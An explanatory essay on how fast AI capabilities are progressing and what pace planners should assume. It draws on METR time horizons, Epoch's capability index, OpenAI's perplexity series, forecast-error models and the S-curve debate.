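# Should the AI industry plan for continued or faster AI progress?

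## What is assumed about the pace of AI progress, and how the pace is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in the 2020s, especially large general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. These models write text and computer code, solve mathematical problems and increasingly complete long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. The companies that build them order chips and electricity years ahead, governments draft rules long before they take effect, and firms that use AI train staff for work that next year's model may be able to do. All of them assume something about how fast the models will improve, even if they haven't written it down.

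Assumptions about the pace of AI progress differ. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" and called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. The technology writer Ramez Naam looked at records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that AI does far worse on real research work than the popular charts imply, and that it is also improving more slowly there. The two men disagree partly because they rely on different measurements.

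### A planning assumption is not a forecast

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability. A planning assumption is the rate of progress someone plans for, which need not be the one they think most likely.

A river town might have a 1% chance each year of a flood that tops its old embankment. The town's engineer would forecast no flood next year, and she would be right ninety-nine times in a hundred. She still builds the new wall to withstand such a flood, because the chance of at least one over fifty years is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and losing the town would be far worse than wasting some concrete on a wall that turns out too high. A farmer downstream may agree with her odds and still graze his cattle on the flood meadow, since he can move them in an afternoon.

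Two people can agree about how fast AI is likely to progress and still plan for different rates. People arguing about AI often overlook this. Someone who wants a government to prepare for very fast progress isn't necessarily claiming that it is likely, so evidence that it is unlikely doesn't refute her. A critic would have to show that such progress is so unlikely, or preparing for it so expensive, that the preparation isn't worthwhile. But choosing a rate to plan for still requires forecasts. An engineer planning for a large flood needs a record of the river to know that such a flood comes about once a century and not once in a million years.

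### Four paths to 2030

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, published a working paper with four scenarios for AI progress that planners can use as assumptions. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) bases these scenarios on the research literature, interviews with experts and extrapolation of past trends. The UK government also has its own scenarios.

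The first path is a plateau, in which capabilities stay close to their present level for years. AI systems in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still invent facts and fail unpredictably, and someone has to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. Adoption of AI at work can keep rising long after the models have stopped improving, because companies go on finding uses for the models they have.

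In a slowdown, capabilities still improve, but more slowly than they have recently. By 2030, AI systems in this scenario are useful assistants that can operate a computer, navigate the web and deal with other people to a limited extent on a user's behalf. They finish well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, but people still have to define the tasks and review the important decisions.

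If progress continues at about the recent measured rate, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month. They work largely alone within the direction and limits that people set, but are still weak at learning on the job and handling messy real situations. The last path is acceleration, in which the rate of improvement rises. AI systems then match or surpass people at cognitive work in general and pursue broad strategic goals, which they can revise when circumstances change. AI-controlled robots do complex jobs in many industries, though most still lag behind human workers.

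Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence rules out none of the four paths. They offer the paths as aids to discussion and decline to assign probabilities, and they report that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress. A planner can therefore use the paper to see what might happen, but not how likely it is. The paper's evidence also stops at October 2025, so its "present level" is now more than a year old.

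### How METR derives a time horizon

The best-known record of AI's pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down. METR accepts free computing credits from the big AI companies, but no money.

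The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. (It does not show how long the model itself runs.) To find it, METR first assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, that a computer can score automatically, and times skilled people as they do them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds at each. Models generally do worse on the longer tasks. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. In symbols:

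p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two as large as the step from ten hours to twenty, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as 14 hours at 50% success and 1 hour at 80%. Putting both figures into the formula gives a steepness, β, of about 0.53. This is a shallow curve, which implies that the model fails at about one in sixteen of the tasks that take a person five minutes and succeeds at two in five of those that take thirty hours. A 14-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model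 can be left to do two days' work unsupervised. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the 50% and 80% horizons had historically moved together but had recently diverged. The 80% horizon matters more to a user when failure has serious consequences or is hard to spot.

METR measures the pace by plotting the logarithm of successive frontier models' horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, the period in which the horizon doubles. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists values that allow a rough estimate by hand: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon grew 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is about five and a half doublings in 29 months, or roughly one every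 five months. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 it doubled twice in six months. Lee has 12 hours for Opus 4.6 where Todd has 14, probably because METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026 and cut recent values by up to a fifth.

Critics still object to what the tasks leave out. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks are contrived. METR has acknowledged much of the second point, noting that its original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other people or programs to negotiate with, and seldom penalized mistakes.

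### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is broader than METR's suite. By Todd's count, it combines 37 benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with rules for scoring them) into a single score per model.

The obstacle is that models from different years seldom have informative scores on the same benchmarks. A 2026 model gets nearly everything right on the tests of 2023, and a 2023 model would have got nearly everything wrong on the tests of 2026. Epoch borrows its solution, item response theory, from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. The theory treats a model's ability and a question's difficulty as positions on the same line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a companion index of mathematics questions.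 The chance that model i answers question j correctly is:

σ(a_j (θ_i − b_j))

In this formula, θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. With a_j set to 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed scores. If one model has scores on an old test and an intermediate one, and another model has scores on the intermediate test and a new one, the intermediate test determines the difference in ability between the two models. That in turn determines the difference in difficulty between the old and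 new tests. The ECI applies the same reasoning to whole benchmarks.

ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon on METR's chart.

### The pace in late 2026

METR's estimate of the pace of progress depends on the fit's start date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision of the original suite, gives estimates for several periods, and the right-hand column below shows each as growth over a year.

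| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 200 days | about 3.5-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

METR's figures for the longest window range from 196 to 207 days. METR already suspected in its original report that the recent pace was faster, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, that suspicion was based on six data points.

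METR published a newer measurement on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The horizon is now about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures deserve some caution because they are third-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which takes them from the news site The Information, though they fall comfortably between the lower two rows of the table. METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

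The ECI shows a similar pace of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate is about 15 points a year, so the earlier one was about 8. In Epoch AI's running table of frontier scores, the score rises from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, which is also about 15 points a year. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) lists a score of 167, so the rate since GPT-5 is about 16. By Naam's rule of thumb, 15 points a year means that the time horizon doubles every four months. The agreement with METR offers some reassurance, but both measures rely heavily on coding and mathematics, so a distortion common to those tests would affect both.

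Epoch has also tested directly whether capabilities accelerated. Its April 2026 report used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the index of mathematics questions, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve can always fit past data closely, Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

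On three of the four measures, a single straight line was not the best predictor. The best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It adds that there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change in trend.

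The best fit was two straight lines, which means that the rate of progress went up once, in 2024, and has held roughly steady since. This supports assuming that progress will continue at the new rate, but does not by itself support assuming that the rate will keep rising. Several steadily steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch says it cannot pin down the growth rate.

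How much turns on the choice of rate becomes plain when one goes back to the OECD's third path, with its month-long tasks in 2030. Naam puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, at 4 hours. A working month is about 170 hours, or 5.4 doublings away. With a doubling every seven months, the trend that Hobbs and colleagues report in their annex, frontier models get there around the middle of 2029, much as the OECD path has it. With a doubling every four months they get there early in 2028. Both count as "continued progress", and they differ by well over a year. (Both also assume that a month on METR's tidy tasks equals a month of professional work, which is generous.)

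### OpenAI's perplexity series

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Laboratories rarely share such figures, but Pachocki did so because he wants developers to agree on common safety limits that use this measure as one of their yardsticks.

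Log-perplexity, also known as the loss, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities over every token in a test text. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to get what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to a typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47% on the right token.

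Two days later METR published an analysis of the series. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

No other public record shows so sharp a change, but the change does not mean that AI now improves seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, points out that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives the numbers from his comparison in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively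 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a better loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

The loss barely moved in 2024 and 2025, while measured capabilities climbed fast. A planner who watched only the loss would have assumed a plateau and been badly wrong. In 2026 the loss fell sharply, but the ECI kept rising at about the same rate, at least until September.

The break may also have a more mundane explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research more or less at once. If so, the long-run average is the better guide. That average is a fall of roughly 0.06 a year, from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, which is much slower than the recent decline but much faster than the earlier one. OpenAI attributes most of the steepening to long-term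 investment in research and computing power and only part of it to automation, which is compatible with gw's explanation.

The numbers may be slightly off. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change, which would distort any comparison of per-token averages. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Either way, the series has only thirteen models, and only some of them fall after the break.

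### How a reading misleads

Measurements of progress over a few months often rest on one or two models. When Mythos Preview appeared in the spring of 2026, Todd estimated that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's in-house index. He still declined to call it an acceleration, since one model is only one data point. The model also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not repeat at the same rate, and outside estimates placed it on trend on Epoch's index.

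A company that is catching up can also appear to show a general acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, splits the ECI by company. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its old rate. Anthropic's results alone would have shown a sharp break through 2026, while the industry's trend was nearly straight. Even the 2024 speed-up may have been a one-off. A contributor to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale, in which case it would have moved the older trend forward by less than a year.

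Another problem arises when too few tasks are hard enough for the newest models. METR needs models to fail some long tasks, because those failures show where the success rate drops. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, and Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With so few hard tasks left, a couple of results either way can move the estimate by many hours. METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", and described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The longer tasks in the November suite matter for this reason. The time horizon is hardest to measure for the first half of 2026, which is also when people talked most about acceleration.

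Adding harder tasks of the same kind would not make the suite less narrow. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's internal work and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Converting ECI scores to METR's scale would predict tasks more than thirty times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly from June to October 2026. That evidence is weak because it covers only four months, and researchers may hand over harder work as the models get better. Still, Epoch's own testing supports his doubts about the level of the horizon. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the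 two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Outsiders mostly measure the models that companies have released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curves in Anthropic's December reply include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Public data still give the right rate of progress, only later, if the delay between building a model and releasing it stays constant, but they understate the rate if the delay grows. The effect of leaving out internal models can be modest. METR's study of Anthropic included internal models and found the company's models improving at about twice their former rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports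 that recent internal releases moved the estimate from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compared two of the internal models in that study with public models of the same date and found the internal ones ahead by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

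## Starting from continued progress, and how far a trend can be trusted

The measurements of late 2026 show how fast AI has progressed recently, but a planner needs an estimate for the next few years. The simplest starting point is to assume that the recent rate will continue unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise. On this view, anyone who predicts a break in the trend should be able to name its cause and say roughly when it will happen.

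### Why continuation is the default

AI progress comes from thousands of people improving chips, data centres, training methods, data and the software around the models, all at the same time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains why this tends to make overall progress smooth. Where lines of research can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of their contributions, and much of the fluctuation cancels out because the lines are partly independent. With 25 equal and fully independent lines, the total would fluctuate only a fifth as much, relative to its size, as a single line does. Where the lines depend on one another, the others limit how much a breakthrough in one can speed up overall progress.

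Shah and colleagues use this argument against sudden jumps. It also counts against sudden stops, but less strongly, because a shortage of one thing, such as electricity, can delay all the lines if they depend on one another, and most of them draw on the same pool of investment.

People who examine the causes of progress one at a time tend to underestimate the total progress. They know what limits the current method but can't account for the one that will replace it, because nobody has developed it yet. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) gives the example of airspeed records. They rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the previous one reached its limit. They then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

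For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which gives a central guess of seven more years. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted a years has probability a/(a + t) of lasting another t years, so this one has a 7/9 (78%) chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending before then.

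The answer depends heavily on when you start counting. Alexander's own rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch's tests date a change to 2024. A trend about two and a half years old has a 56% chance of lasting another two years (2.5/4.5), so the chance of a change, which could be a speed-up or a slowdown, doubles to 44%. On this reasoning, a planner can be fairly confident that AI will keep improving, but much less confident that the present rate will continue.

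### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

The DeepMind paper documents unusually well how a developer chose its planning assumptions and why. It covers how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Shah and colleagues define as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

DeepMind's paper on AGI safety assumes that developers will keep building frontier models within the current paradigm, loosely defined as learning and search with growing computing power and data and more efficient algorithms. These inputs produced the gains so far and can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until 2030, and no rival approach looks nearly as promising. Companies have also bought chips and trained staff for this approach, which discourages them from leaving it. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on this part of the paper,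 told the podcaster Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the assumption would hold even if developers replaced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but not if they built AI by uploading human brains.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level. Computers already beat every human at chess and Go and predict protein structures better than any scientist, and AI systems are becoming more general. They found no principled argument that progress should stop once AI matches the best people.

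Shah and colleagues assume that nobody knows the dates, because published forecasts differ by decades and forecasters have a poor record. They therefore treat a wide range of dates as plausible, including some before 2030. They also think progress could plausibly accelerate, because AI that automates research could speed up the development of better AI. Some economic models of growth allow this feedback loop, and estimates of the returns to software research are close to the level needed to sustain it, though the evidence is inconclusive.

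Their remaining assumption, approximate continuity, is that capabilities should rise fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, without large jumps. Such jumps have been rare in the history of technology. Average scores across many benchmarks have also been fairly predictable from training compute, and even on a single task, models have seldom gone straight from guessing to scoring above 90%. Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be very fast. If automated researchers multiplied research effort tenfold in a year, capabilities could rise sharply within that year and still follow the same curve when plotted against effort.

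Shah and colleagues derive an "anytime" approach from these assumptions, meaning safety measures that a developer could put in place at short notice. Powerful systems may arrive before 2030, so a theoretical programme that needs fifteen years may finish too late. These systems will probably come out of the current paradigm, so measures that fit today's training methods should fit them too. Because progress may accelerate, developers may have little time to react and will have to hand some of the safety work to AI. The assumption of continuity makes the plan manageable, because a developer can test its measures on each generation of models and prepare only for the next few steps in scale.

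DeepMind assumes that developers will keep building AI within the current paradigm and that fast progress is possible, but not that progress will be fast. Shah and colleagues say that if the paradigm stops producing progress, much of their research becomes irrelevant, but most of the danger it was meant to prevent does not arise. If a different paradigm replaces it, many of the plans fail and the company has to replan. Albanie told Filan that they would very likely replan within the five years in any case, and that they keep some slower research going in case there is time for it.

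### Two years ahead from a twelve-hour horizon

To forecast a time horizon, a planner has to assume a rate of growth. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every d days, it will be 12 × 2^(730/d) hours two years later. The table uses METR's longest and shortest estimates of the doubling time, and a four-month doubling time between them. It converts hours to working time using a 40-hour week, a 170-hour month and a 2,000-hour year.

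| Assumed pace | Doublings in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | As working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | 12 hours | a day and a half |
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.5 | 138 hours | three and a half weeks |
| Doubling every four months | 6 | 768 hours | four and a half months |
| Doubling every 89 days | 8.2 | about 3,500 hours | a year and nine months |

The last three rows all describe continued progress, yet the longest horizon is 25 times the shortest. A company might give a model with a three-week horizon the jobs it now gives to a contractor, while jobs of nearly two years are whole projects. If the model needs to succeed 80% of the time, the starting horizon is about one hour, Todd's figure for Opus 4.6, and the same doublings give roughly 12, 64 and 295 hours.

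Part of this projection can already be checked. The three rates predict 24, 40 and 62 hours for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. The close match with the middle rate is partly luck, since the Astra figure is rough and METR changed its tasks in between, but the slowest rate already looks too slow.

Doublings may also differ in difficulty. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to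 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Frontier models crossed the easy stretch somewhere between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 3 hours, so part of the growth in those years was easier to achieve. Growth since then has still been fast, without an easy stretch. But nearly all the values in the table are beyond the range of the tasks METR had when it measured Opus 4.6. Nobody knows whether going from 100 hours to 200 is as hard as going from 6 to 12, or much harder.

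### How error grows with distance

Even if the trend holds on average, a forecast gets less accurate the further ahead it goes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how much accuracy falls and tests the result on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

They treat technological progress as a random walk with drift:

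y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change per period), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, a technology that has a bad year starts the next year from the cost it reached, whereas in the more common model it returns to its old trend line. The shocks in a random walk therefore accumulate.

To forecast T periods ahead, one takes the latest value and adds the estimated drift T times. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The T future shocks contribute a variance of T × K². The estimated drift is also a little off, because it is an average over only m past changes. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecaster adds the same mistaken drift T times, it contributes T² × K²/m. Together:

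expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (T + T²/m)

The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) corrects for the forecaster having to estimate K from the same short record. It matters only when m is small.

For an AI forecast two years ahead, with a quarter of a year as the period, T is 8. A record that begins in 2024 has about 8 quarterly changes, so the formula gives 1.4 × (8 + 8) = 22.4, for a typical error of 4.7K. A record that begins in 2019 has about 28, which gives 1.08 × (8 + 2.3) = 11.1 and a typical error of 3.3K. Even an endless record would leave a typical error of 2.8K, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data.

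Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon's growth in a typical quarter differs from its trend by a third of a doubling. A two-year forecast based on the short record would then typically be off by 1.6 doublings, a factor of 3 in either direction. One based on the long record would typically be off by 1.1 doublings, a factor of just over 2.

Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the factor for the short record from 3 to 4.7. Around a central forecast of 768 hours, this gives a range from about 160 to 3,600 hours, which is nearly the whole distance between the slowest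 and the fastest growth in the table. About one outcome in three would fall outside this range.

For most technologies, a longer record is the better choice. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved steadily as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested. But this works only if the whole record comes from the same process, and AI's record has a break in 2024. Fitting all 28 quarters gives a smaller calculated error, but around a rate that is probably out of date. METR's 207-day doubling comes from a fit of this kind, and by September 2026 the horizon was longer than it predicted. A planner can avoid mixing the two trends by using only the record since the break, but that means accepting a wider range.

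The formula may also understate the uncertainty in forecasts of AI progress. The fastest-improving technologies in the study were the least predictable, and the cost of the fastest, DNA sequencing, fell by 0.84 a year on the logarithmic scale. A time horizon that doubles every four months rises by about 2.1 a year on the same scale, much faster than anything Farmer and Lafond tested. They also kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the full record, and dropped 13 others, including nuclear power. Their results therefore don't show how often improving technologies stop improving.

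Forecasts based on a cause of progress are not necessarily more accurate than forecasts based on time. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasts based on computing power could well make the same errors as those based on time, since compute and capabilities have both grown steadily with time.

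### How past forecasts turned out

Since 2024, people who said AI progress was slowing have mostly been wrong, though in one case they started from a correct observation. In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs, and many readers concluded that AI progress had stalled. OpenAI's perplexity series suggests the reports were right about pretraining. But the first reasoning model had come out two months earlier, and overall progress had already sped up.

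Many users were similarly disappointed by GPT-5 in August 2025, and some commentators took it as a sign that progress was stalling. Yet GPT-5's horizon was about three hours, while a doubling every seven months from GPT-4 would have given little more than one hour. People probably compared GPT-5 with the models from that spring, and a few months of progress are hard to notice in ordinary use.

Researchers' forecasts have moved the same way. Shah and colleagues cite surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 13-year change between the last two surveys suggests that what happened in between surprised the researchers.

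Many older forecasts erred in the other direction, expecting AI to progress faster than it did. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A decade later the mathematician I. J. Good expected a machine of roughly human intelligence in 1993, give or take ten years.

Anthropic has made the boldest recent forecast of any developer. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a way to test this forecast. Among other criteria, the forecast fails if AI clearly can't do nearly all AI research and development without human help by the start of July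 2027. The post gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

The post also works backwards to what Anthropic should have expected along the way. It starts from the timeline in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Real progress was somewhat behind that scenario by late 2025, so the post compresses the remaining steps into 60% of their original time. On the resulting schedule, AI would usually succeed at day-long engineering tasks inside an AI company by March 2026, two-week tasks by June and tasks of many months by September. The post roughly converts METR's time horizon to these internal tasks by halving it.

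Progress kept up with this schedule at first. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026, which converts to a working day. The June step was 160 hours on METR's scale, but GPT-6 Astra reached only about 40 in the autumn. The forecast could still come true by July 2027, but only if progress sped up enormously.

Redwood Research erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. It extrapolated METR's trend at too slow a rate and forecast a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached that in the spring, and the autumn figure was about two and a half times as high. Redwood's error was still far smaller than Anthropic's. These few well-known cases are not a proper sample, but they favour planning by extrapolating a recent trend and re-measuring it often.

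### The S-curve objection

No exponential trend goes on forever. An epidemic grows exponentially until too few people are left to infect, then levels off in an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. In the University of Pennsylvania preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that such a curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

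A new model exceeded that curve's ceiling almost at once. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which this one had in June 2025, so it could at most double from there. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about three hours, which puts the ceiling at about six hours. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month with a horizon of 12 hours. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators*, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that continued the trend on the same day as the preprint, "effectively debunking the paper in real time".

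The failure illustrates a general difficulty with dating an inflection point in advance. A sigmoid has the form

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection and k is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − t₀)), a plain exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves that early curve unchanged, so early data can't separate a low ceiling soon from a high ceiling later. Three doubling times before the inflection, the sigmoid runs only 11% below the exponential. METR's margins of error are far too wide to reveal such a gap.

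The data contain so little information that the result depends heavily on the fitting method. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in hours, which gives the few latest models most of the influence. METR fits the logarithm, so a given percentage error counts the same at 4 minutes as at 3 hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that the data alone aren't enough to choose between them. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible too.

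Their second model, which deserves more attention than the first, treats an AI system's capability as the product of base ability and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially as long as new curves keep starting, and levels off after the last one. Defenders of continuation often describe progress the same way, as a stack of S-curves, so the two sides disagree about whether the next curve will start in time.

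Fitted to METR's data, this model puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. The first date fits OpenAI's pretraining loss, which was flat in 2024 and 2025, but not the steep fall in loss that followed. METR's November 2026 measurement shows no flattening either, though it covers only a few months after the predicted flattening. If time horizons barely grow in 2027, the model will have been roughly right about the timing.

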